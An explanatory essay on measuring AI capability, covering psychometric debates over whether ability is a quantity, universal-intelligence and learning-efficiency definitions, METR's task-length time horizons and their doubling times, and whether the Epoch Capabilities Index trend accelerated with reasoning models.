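Psychologists have had a version of this argument about people for decades. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, says researchers have to show that an attribute is a quantity before they can devise a procedure for measuring it. Michell (2000), in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, accuses psychologists who build mental tests of skipping that first step and ignoring that they skipped it.

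Quantities, unlike mere rankings, can be added. A three-metre plank is exactly as long as a one-metre plank and a two-metre plank laid end to end. It is much less clear what adding two abilities would mean. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, grants that psychologists can sometimes explain why one question is harder than another, but they have no theory of what would make a question require exactly twice as much ability.

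Michell partly blames the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who popularised the distinction between ordinal, interval and ratio scales. In 1946 Stevens defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules. By that definition, any test with a scoring rule measures something, and no one has to ask whether intelligence is a quantity.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, conceded much of this for older test theory but defended item response theory, the family of models to which Epoch's index belongs. Their best example was the Rasch model, the simplest member of the family:

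odds of a right answer = e^(ability − difficulty)

One more unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e, or about 2.7, on every question. Someone whose odds were 1 to 1 on a hard question and 10 to 1 on an easy one would now have odds of 2.7 to 1 and 27 to 1. Gains from 0 to 1 and from 3 to 4 are therefore equal in the sense that both multiply the odds by the same factor. Chess ratings have the same property, since a lead of 100 points gives an expected score of about 64% whether the players are beginners or masters.

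Epoch's index lacks this property because its benchmarks have different slopes, so the same gain in points multiplies the odds by more on one test than on another. Lewis suggests that researchers could look for benchmarks with equal slopes and build a Rasch scale from those. But if researchers chose the tests because they fit the model, the good fit would be poor evidence for the model. The scale would also still measure success at answering benchmark questions, which may not be what anyone wants to know about AI.

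### A test for equal units

The theory of conjoint measurement provides a way to look for additive structure without assuming any curve. Michell has long urged psychologists to use it. In this imaginary example, three models take three benchmarks.

| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y | Benchmark Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75% | 60% | 45% |
| Model B | 55% | 50% | 40% |
| Model C | 50% | 35% | 20% |

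Model A outscores model B, and B outscores model C, on every benchmark. Every model scores highest on benchmark X and lowest on benchmark Z, so the order of the models and of the benchmarks is clear. Suppose also that a higher score always means a larger gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty.

1. A scores higher on Y (60%) than B does on X (55%), so A − Y is larger than B − X.
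2. B scores higher on Z (40%) than C does on Y (35%), so B − Z is larger than C − Y.
3. Adding the two and cancelling B and Y from both sides, A − Z must be larger than C − X.

A should therefore score higher on Z than C does on X, but A scores 45% and C scores 50%. If all three benchmarks share the same curve, no set of abilities and difficulties could produce these results, whatever the curve's shape. Researchers call this check double cancellation, and AI benchmark results could fail it. A single small violation might be chance, and passing would not prove that the units are equal, because there are infinitely many further conditions of the same type.

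Borsboom and Mellenbergh argued that psychologists do test the assumption of quantity whenever they check whether an item response model fits. Psychologists can't test it separately from the model's other assumptions, such as the shape of the curve, but scientists generally test hypotheses together, and psychologists do reject models that fit badly. Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, replied that when a model fails, psychologists blame one of the other assumptions. A good fit isn't strong evidence of quantity either, since answers to questions designed around an order rather than a quantity have also fitted the Rasch model.

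Michell argues that more careful testing would destroy the units. If testers could remove all chance from a test, each person would solve every question up to some level and none beyond it. The results would show which two questions a person's ability falls between, but not how far apart those questions are. Michell compares this to an astronomer who sees planets around a star through haze, loses sight of them when the haze clears, and would reasonably conclude that the haze produced them.

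Lewis is less sure that this is fatal. A question that everyone above a threshold gets right shows only whether a person is above it, while a question that people get right with different probabilities can reveal more about each of them, if that variation reflects ability. For AI benchmarks, though, much of the smoothness comes from the mix of questions the makers chose.

### Linking school tests across ages

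The closest human equivalent of Epoch's index is vertical scaling, in which testers link exams for different school years to track children's progress. A seven-year-old and a fifteen-year-old can't usefully take the same exam, so testers use questions shared by neighbouring year groups to make the links, much as Epoch uses models tested on both old and new benchmarks.

Lewis describes the results as notoriously dependent on method. Some methods show children's progress speeding up as they get older and others show it slowing down, and there is little reason to prefer one over another. The earlier table of three curves shows how this can happen if its rows are read as school years instead of models.

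People who test children also have much better data. They may have hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of pupils, while Epoch has only a few dozen benchmarks and about 200 models.

### How much survives without equal units

Epoch AI maintains that its index is linear in capability, but adds that other things people care about need not be linear in the index. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. At 14 points a year, the index would rise by a fixed amount each year while task length increased sevenfold.

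This position is reasonable if "capability" means what the formula estimates. But if readers take it to mean intelligence in some broader sense, Epoch has no separate measure of intelligence to check the units against.

Lewis concedes that the choice among ordinary curves makes little difference to the broad picture. If every model's index score is replaced with its rank, which discards the distances between models, the ranks still correlate with the original scores at about 0.97. A chart of ranks over time looks much like a chart of scores.

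That concession is smaller than it sounds. In the first table, the accelerating and slowing columns each correlate with the steady column at 0.96. Such a high correlation shows that the models have improved a great deal and in a consistent order, but it doesn't show whether the rise is steady or the yearly gain more than quadruples.

Ranks have a problem too, because they depend on how many models companies release. If a company releases one greatly improved model, the top rank goes up by one, but if it releases a hundred small upgrades ending in the same model, the top rank goes up by a hundred.

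Some differences can be compared in size without exact units. Lewis points out that people can agree that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States, although nobody has a unit of democracy. Similarly, the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-5 was clearly larger than that from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. Such judgements can reveal a dramatic change of pace, but they are too coarse to show whether AI gained 12 points in one year and 16 in the next.

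Temperature measurement once had this problem. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently as they warm, so thermometers that agreed at two fixed points disagreed in between, and neither liquid was obviously the right one to use. Physicists achieved equal units by improving their instruments and their theory of heat together over a long time. Lewis allows that the measurement of AI could develop the same way, but notes that it has few fixed points like the freezing and boiling of water.

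### Universal intelligence

Another approach is to define machine intelligence mathematically, without reference to people or existing tests. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that an intelligent agent can achieve goals in many different environments. An agent is anything that acts, such as a program or a person. An environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards, such as a game. The agent's score is

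Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- *V(π, μ)* is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, between 0 and 1.
- *K(μ)* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight.
- *Σ* adds up the results over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth number is 58. Legg and Hutter regard choosing 10 as a sign of intelligence, so they reward agents that do well in simple environments.

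Suppose there are only three environments. A specialist plays perfect chess and fails at everything else, while a generalist is decent at simple tasks and poor at chess.

| Environment | Program length | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Maze | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Chess | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 | 0.1 |

The specialist scores 1/32, or 0.03. The generalist scores 0.8/4 + 0.6/8 + 0.1/32, or 0.28. Real chess would need a far longer program, so IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score almost nothing for its skill. Legg and Hutter accept this result because they want to measure general intelligence.

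The units are equal by definition, because 0.01 always stands for the same amount of weighted reward. But a yearly trend would be of little use. The score can never exceed 1, so it can't rise by a fixed amount indefinitely. Individual hard tasks also barely affect it, since mastering an environment with a 30-bit description adds at most about a billionth. Nor can the score be calculated, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to turn the definition into a practical test, which can only approximate the score.

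A more basic objection is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in or, formally, on the reference machine that runs it. Suppose chess takes 2 bits to describe on another machine and the coin game takes 5. The specialist now scores 0.25 and the generalist 0.13, so their order has reversed although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter reply that switching machines changes program lengths by no more than a fixed number of bits, which should be small for reasonable machines. A small difference matters little when program length is the final result, but in the intelligence score, a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of about 1,000.

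Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that any behaviour a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, scores as close to the maximum as one likes under some choice of machine. Such a machine gives enormous weight to an environment that ends all rewards as soon as the agent departs from the chosen behaviour. Leike and Hutter consider these machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One could require the machine to have a short translation into some standard machine, but Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that someone then has to choose the standard.

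Economists and decision theorists can also object to the weights on principle. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence. Without the razor, some other rule would have to set the weights, and the score would depend on that rule.

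### Efficiency of learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed a different definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A program can become skilled at a task because its developers built in the right knowledge or trained it on huge numbers of examples, and neither shows much intelligence. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, the score for one task is

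efficiency = difficulty of generalising ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

and the system's intelligence is a weighted average over many tasks. The difficulty of generalising is high when the final test differs greatly from anything the system has practised. If two programs with the same built-in knowledge reach the same level in a new card game, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000, the first has learned far more from each game.

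Counting the examples a model needs to learn a certain kind of task could in principle give a meaningful yearly trend. If the best model needed 1,000 examples one year, 500 the next and 250 the year after, efficiency would double each year. That steady percentage growth would be a fixed yearly gain in points only on a logarithmic scale.

The other terms in Chollet's formula are hard to measure. Without access to the training data, outsiders can't measure how new a task is or how much experience went into learning it. Chollet's full definition also measures knowledge and difficulty by the lengths of programs, so the results depend on the choice of reference machine.

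Chollet's practical test was a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles, the first version of ARC-AGI. Researchers usually report the share of puzzles a model solves, so the result has the ordinary problems of a benchmark score. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) also found that models with higher ARC-AGI scores didn't necessarily do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. This is awkward for anyone who wants a single measure of useful ability, but less so for Chollet, because giving a pleasant answer to a familiar question takes little new learning.

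### Measuring generality instead

Instead of intelligence, Dhar and colleagues would rather measure generality, meaning how well a model performs across a wide range of tasks. Their basic score is the model's average result on tasks drawn at random from a collection. They don't assume that a single hidden ability explains why results on different tasks correlate, since overlap in what the tasks demand could produce the same correlations, as in Thomson's theory of many small mental processes.

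The average has clear units. If a model completes 40% of a large collection of tasks one year, 50% the next and 60% the year after, its progress is steady in the sense that it gains the same number of tasks each year. The average can't rise above 100%.

To follow that trend, however, researchers have to keep drawing tasks from the same collection. Dhar and colleagues reject the idea of a permanent set of important tasks, and they see an advantage in letting generality include new tasks as people's needs change. Once the collection changes, a rise from 50% to 60% may mean that the model improved or that the tasks became easier. It is reasonable to want both current tasks and comparable scores, but updating the tasks makes the scores harder to compare.

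Their paper also offers a second measure, which takes into account how a model's success falls off with difficulty. It defines generality as 1 divided by the spread of success across difficulty levels, and it behaves strangely over time. Suppose that one model solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, while a later one solves every task up to difficulty 4. With the paper's formula, the spread is

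S = √(H³ ÷ 12)

where H is the highest difficulty that the model can manage. This gives 0.29 for the earlier model and 2.31 for the later one, so generality falls from 3.5 to 0.43. The later model can do everything the earlier one could and much more, yet its score is eight times lower. The measure may help to distinguish reliable models from erratic ones of similar ability, but a yearly trend in it could go down while models improved.

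The calculation also needs a number for each task's difficulty. Dhar and colleagues require only that these numbers increase with the resources a task takes. The numbers can therefore be stretched in any way that keeps the tasks in the same order, and each way gives the models different scores.

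## The length of tasks that AI can complete

One way to avoid an arbitrary scale is to use a unit from outside AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. It rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. Hours form a ratio scale, but they measure the tasks, and whether they also measure the models' ability is a separate question.

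### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. It has five steps.

1. *Choose tasks.* The original set had 170, most of them in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person three seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a program for testing share trades run 30 times faster takes eight hours.
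2. *Time people.* METR's staff timed themselves on the shortest tasks and hired professionals, with about five years' experience on average, for most of the others. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4), or two hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.
3. *Run the model.* The model tries each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the pass mark is roughly what a skilled person achieves.
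4. *Fit a curve.* A computer finds the S-shaped curve that best predicts the model's success from the logarithm of the human time.
5. *Read off the horizon.* It is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve in step 4 is

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This is nearly the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. But Epoch has to infer difficulty from the models' own scores, while METR gets it from people with a stopwatch.

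Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a time horizon of 59 minutes. It completed 80% of tasks that take people about 15 minutes. The S-curve reaches 80% at 1.39, and the natural logarithm of 59 ÷ 15 is 1.37, so β is very close to 1. With β at exactly 1, the formula simplifies to h ÷ (h + t), which gives these chances:

| Human time | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
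| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 59 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 8 hours | 11% |

The real results were less smooth. Success rates jumped at the one-minute mark, where one collection of tasks ended and another began.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon describes the difficulty of the task, and that models usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. Readers often mistake the time horizon for how long a model can work unsupervised. A long list of easy tasks also doesn't count as a long task. For example, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one.

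A 50% success rate is too low for most work, and the horizon shrinks quickly at higher rates. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%. Many users would rather know the 99% horizon, but METR (2026) estimates that measuring it would take about 300 very different tasks at each length. Those tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If mistakes in the instructions or scoring made 2% impossible, no model could reach 99% at any length.

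### Doubling times

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, plotted by release date. They found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days). METR (2026) published new estimates in January, using a revised set of 228 tasks. Later that year, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

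If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12 ÷ d) each year. That factor is about 3.3 for a doubling time of seven months and about 10 for a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Measurement | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, models from 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days | 3.3 times |
| Original tasks, models since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Revised tasks, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
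| Revised tasks, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Revised tasks, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Some of these differences come from the choice of tasks. With the revised set, the estimate for the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. The two models came out 29 months apart, so the old estimates imply a doubling every 6.2 months and the new ones every 4.9 months. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which produces a slightly different trend. The estimated doubling time for models since 2019 hardly changed because METR had to reuse its old estimates for the three earliest models.

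By November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. An hour would have grown to about seven hours in that time if it had doubled every seven months, and to about 47 if it had doubled every 3.6 months. The actual result is between the two, but METR changed the tasks along the way, so the first and last horizons alone are a poor guide to the growth rate.

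### A straight line and an exponential can agree

This exponential growth fits the roughly steady rise of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2024, because Ho and colleagues found a simple link between capability and time horizon. On the scale of their Rosetta Stone paper,

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85. GPT-5's capability of 2.65 gives exp(5.20), or about three hours, which lies between METR's two estimates for that model. The table starts from GPT-4's capability and adds 0.55 units a year, the average gain of the best models in the Rosetta Stone paper.

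| Year | Capability | Horizon | Gain in capability | Gain in horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | | |
| 1 | 2.15 | 29 minutes | 0.55 | 25 minutes |
| 2 | 2.70 | 3.6 hours | 0.55 | 3.2 hours |
| 3 | 3.25 | 28 hours | 0.55 | 24 hours |

Both columns describe the same progress. Each year's gain in capability multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, so the horizon doubles about every four months.

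METR reports that an exponential curve fits the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete much better than a straight line does. That length could therefore rise by a fixed number of doublings each year, but not by a fixed number of hours.

Lewis attributes the exponential trend to how long the tasks take people. That time grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, so a steady rise in ability shows up as an exponential rise in hours. Suppose a programmer has to find a fault, and each extra level of difficulty multiplies the number of places to look by ten. If a search at the first level takes one minute, searches at the next three levels take ten minutes, 100 minutes and nearly 17 hours. A model that masters one more level each year improves steadily in levels, but its time horizon grows tenfold every year.

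In symbols, if a task of difficulty d takes people a × exp(k × d) minutes, a model that can just manage difficulty d has a horizon of

log h = log a + k × d

Ho and colleagues' equation has this form, with k equal to 3.69. This is consistent with Lewis's explanation but doesn't prove it, because the same equation would hold if ability grew exponentially and the index recorded its logarithm. For a model with β equal to 1, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's formula gives the odds of success as h ÷ t, so h could measure the model's ability just as well as log h.

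### The case for taking hours literally

Hours do have a practical meaning that index points lack, because employers pay for them. Completing a ten-hour task saves ten times as much labour as completing a one-hour task. Taking the logarithm of the hours would obscure this difference for someone estimating the value of AI.

Task length in hours might also reflect how models fail. If a model makes an average of one fatal mistake per hour of human work, halving that rate doubles the length of task it can finish. An exponential rise in hours would then mean an exponential fall in the error rate. Kwa and colleagues' contractors read through failed attempts and found some support for the idea that models had become better at recovering from mistakes. Of 31 failures by a version of GPT-4, 12 came from repeating an action that hadn't worked, compared with two of 32 for o1.

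METR's repeated runs are harder to reconcile with random mistakes. METR normally runs each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt were a coin toss, all six would have the same result on only one task in 32. Whether GPT-5 succeeded therefore depended mostly on the task, even among tasks of similar length.

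The literal reading is reasonable for the cost of work but weaker as a theory of what improves inside the models. It also doesn't make hours a unit of intelligence, since a person who can finish a month-long project isn't 20 times as intelligent as one who can only finish a day's work.

### Disputes over METR's graph

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the effect of this by checking their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as scarce resources or the need to coordinate in real time. Each additional kind lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points, after allowing for the task's length.

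However, AI improved at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner halves. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both. This is good evidence that modest messiness lowers AI performance without slowing its improvement. We can't infer much about very messy work, since no task had more than eight of the 16 features, and Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15.

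The results depend on the choice of people as much as on the choice of tasks. METR's contractors, like new employees, start without knowing the project. On some real problems from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A model with a two-hour horizon may therefore match only 7 to 24 minutes of work by someone who knows the code well.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's AI agents on real research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Applying METR's formula to these rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, if the tasks are assumed to take 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale). The horizon therefore doubled about every five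 months, but this is a rough estimate because it uses only two groups of tasks.

The October figure is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. If OpenAI estimated how long the tasks would take its own researchers, the difference in speed between insiders and newcomers could explain the whole gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds a larger gap at 80% success. It puts the horizon on internal tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while a projection from index scores to METR's scale gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Familiarity with the work probably can't explain a gap that large, but part of it may come from the projection, since METR did not measure those horizons directly.

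METR also accepts that software is a narrow field. It has found exponential growth in other fields too, but with horizons of very different lengths, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The growth rate can also vary with test conditions, even for the same models. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Models like GPT-5.5 had a horizon of roughly three minutes, and the horizon had doubled only about once a year since 2019.

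For its November update, METR added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Companies can train models intensively on problems whose answers a computer can check, so time horizons on such problems may overstate progress on other kinds of task.

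Another weakness is the small number of long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result for tasks of two to four hours was based on six tasks, mostly from cybersecurity contests, and that a company could raise its score by training on such contests. METR keeps most of its tasks private to prevent models from learning them. Its revised set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest.

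The resulting estimates are very uncertain. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and notes that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. The ends of this interval are 2.7 doublings apart, or about ten months of progress at the November rate. METR labelled measurements above 16 hours on that set of tasks unreliable.

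Kwa and colleagues reply that the slope of the trend is more certain than any single model's horizon. If the tasks are too easy, every model's horizon comes out too long, which raises the whole line without changing its slope. This reply is weaker for the newest models, because their horizons depend on the few longest tasks, which older models almost always fail. An error in those tasks can raise or lower one end of the line and so change the slope.

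*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, supports METR on most of this. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR's calculation treats as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also ignores the people who failed a task, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for these failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

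The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. Those tasks would then look too short, and the true horizon would have grown faster than METR's graph shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. A similar problem affected Kwa and colleagues' own check with SWE-bench Verified, where the horizon doubled in about 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's tasks over the same period. They attributed the difference to the estimates of human time, which assumed a programmer who already knew the code and were too low, especially for the easiest tasks. Underestimating easy tasks lowers the horizons of early models and makes progress look faster.

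Time horizons become harder to interpret as the tasks get longer. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues projected from their trend that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, a horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would reach 167 hours in about September 2027. But METR's tasks are all self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. METR warns that reasonable people could extend its collection to such projects in different ways and get quite different trends.

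## Whether the trend has been steady over time

Task lengths have grown exponentially, so a fixed yearly gain in points could only appear on a scale like the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Even if the index's units are taken at face value, its best score has risen unevenly since 2023. The rate of increase roughly doubled at some point in 2024, and the score then stayed close to a straight line until the summer of 2026. The record set in November 2026 was well above that line.

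### Six points a year, then fourteen

In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the scores of record-setting models, those that scored higher than every earlier model of their kind. One line covers 10 non-reasoning models and rises by 6 points a year. The other covers 13 reasoning models, starting with o1-mini in September 2024, and rises by 14 points a year. Calculating each group's rate from only its first and last scores gives a result similar to its fitted line.

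| | First model | Last model | Gain | Years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning | GPT-4 (March 2023), 126.2 | GPT-4.5 (February 2025), 137.6 | 11.4 | 1.96 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | o1-mini (September 2024), 136.6 | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), 162.5 | 25.8 | 1.74 | 14.9 |

Epoch's lines also include the models in between. The line for reasoning models rises by 14.2 points a year and the other by 6.4, so the reasoning line is 2.2 times as steep. It was also 4.7 points higher on the day o1-mini came out, which equals about nine months of progress at the slower pace.

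An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that scores rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. It included models from before 2023 and divided them by date instead of by type. Both analyses found that the pace roughly doubled, but April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning models came out, so something other than reasoning models may have started the speed-up.

### The flat year after GPT-4

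The record among non-reasoning models has also risen unevenly. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and almost a year later Claude 3 Opus set the next record with 126.5. Over the following year the record rose by 11.1 points, to GPT-4.5's 137.6. The average of 6 points a year therefore combines a year of almost no progress with a year of rapid progress.

The slope for non-reasoning models depends heavily on GPT-4, the only model from that first year to set a record. A line fitted to the other nine rises by 10.8 points a year instead of 6.4. Leaving out o1-mini, the first model in the reasoning group, barely changes that group's slope, from 14.2 to 13.9. Without these two models, reasoning models improved only 1.3 times as fast as non-reasoning ones.

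GPT-4's score is also among the less certain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. Epoch lists the June 2023 version of GPT-4 separately, at 121.9. If the March version had scored the same, the flat year would become a gain of 4.6 points, and the average gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would be 8 points a year.

Excluding GPT-4 altogether would be a mistake. It was far ahead of its competitors, and a chart that began with Claude 3 Opus would leave out the year they spent catching up. There is some evidence for a slow period before 2024, but not much.

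The trend looks much steadier since September 2024. The record rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, though the pace varied a lot over shorter periods.

| Period | From | To | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September to December 2024 | o1-mini | o1 | 23 |
| December 2024 to October 2025 | o1 | GPT-5 Pro | 9 |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | GPT-5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 21 |
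| April to June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | 6 |

Much of this variation could be measurement error. The 90% intervals for most of these models are three to six points wide, and a two-point error over half a year changes the yearly rate by four points. A fixed yearly gain describes the 21 months as a whole fairly well, but it would have predicted the gain in any particular half-year poorly.

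### Release dates and record-setters

Companies choose when to release a model, which affects the apparent pace of improvement. Suppose a company finishes two models six months apart and the second is 7 points better, a pace of 14 points a year. If the company holds the first back for two months, the releases are only four months apart and the pace appears to be 21 points a year.

Gaps between records can mislead too. By 1 September 2026, when Epoch downloaded the data for its analysis, no model had beaten Claude Fable 5's score from June. The trend line had risen to 165.2, which was 2.7 points above the record. Someone checking that day could have concluded that progress was slowing. Ten weeks later, a new record about 6 points above the line suggested the opposite.

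The trend also depends on how a record is defined. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by only 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in its score, yet it counts as much in the fit as a model that improved the record by 6 points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came within 1.5 points of the record in July 2026 but don't count at all. Because an ordinary line fit weights each model equally, a year with nine record-setting models has nine times the weight of a year with one. This is nearly what happened with the non-reasoning models, nine of which came out within twelve months.

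### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a study from April, looked for a change of pace in four measures of AI progress:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5;
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon;
- a mathematics index, which Epoch built from the answers to individual questions on several benchmarks;
- a similar index for WeirdML, the benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

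For each measure, the researchers compared eight curves. The curves differ in how the yearly gain changes over time.

| Curve | Yearly gain |
|---|---|
| One straight line | constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | constant within each group |
| A line with at most one bend | constant before and after the bend |
| Line with a logarithmic term | grows, but more and more slowly |
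| Quadratic | grows by the same amount each year |
| Power law | grows as a power of time |
| Exponential | grows by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | grows without limit as a certain date approaches |

A flexible curve can fit past scores closely and still forecast poorly, so the researchers tested each curve on scores that had not been used to fit it. For the ECI, they fitted all eight curves to the data up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve's forecasts were from the scores of the next six months. Then they added the next data point and repeated the process until there was no more data to add. The best curve was the one with the smallest average error.

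To check whether the winning curve had won by luck, Epoch AI also repeated the comparison, leaving out one model each time, or a tenth of the days for daily data. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these repeats counted as one of the best. Epoch AI acknowledges that this is a rough check rather than a formal statistical test.

Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models best fitted the data on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. A single straight line best fitted the WeirdML data, which showed no acceleration.

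The researchers also tried four ways of preparing the data, partly because of the problems with release dates. The first used only record-setters, and the second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used the best score available on each day, either holding it flat between records or drawing a straight line from each record to the next. Daily data gives no extra weight to a burst of small releases. All four methods led to the same main conclusions, so neither the release schedule nor the choice of record-setters is likely to explain the whole speed-up.

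The shape of the curve is much less certain. On each of the three measures that sped up, several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines. Over six months, such curves can be nearly impossible to tell apart. For example, one forecast might have the index gain 14 points every year, while another starts at 14 points a year and raises that pace by 3 each year. After six months, the forecast gains are 7 and 7.4 points, a difference too small to detect. After five years, they are 70 and 107.5 points.

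The two-line curve also benefits from hindsight that forecasters in 2024 lacked. The test excludes future scores, but the researchers knew in 2026 that reasoning models had turned out to be important, and they divided the data accordingly. This division improved their predictions, which shows that it is useful for describing what happened, but not that anyone could have predicted the change or that the next one will be visible in advance.

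### False alarms

Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace without separating reasoning from non-reasoning models. They fitted a line with one bend to the best scores on their Rosetta Stone scale and used a computer to choose the date of the bend. The bend came in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or from about 8 to 16 ECI points a year. This 1.95-fold increase was just under the twofold increase they had set as their threshold for an acceleration.

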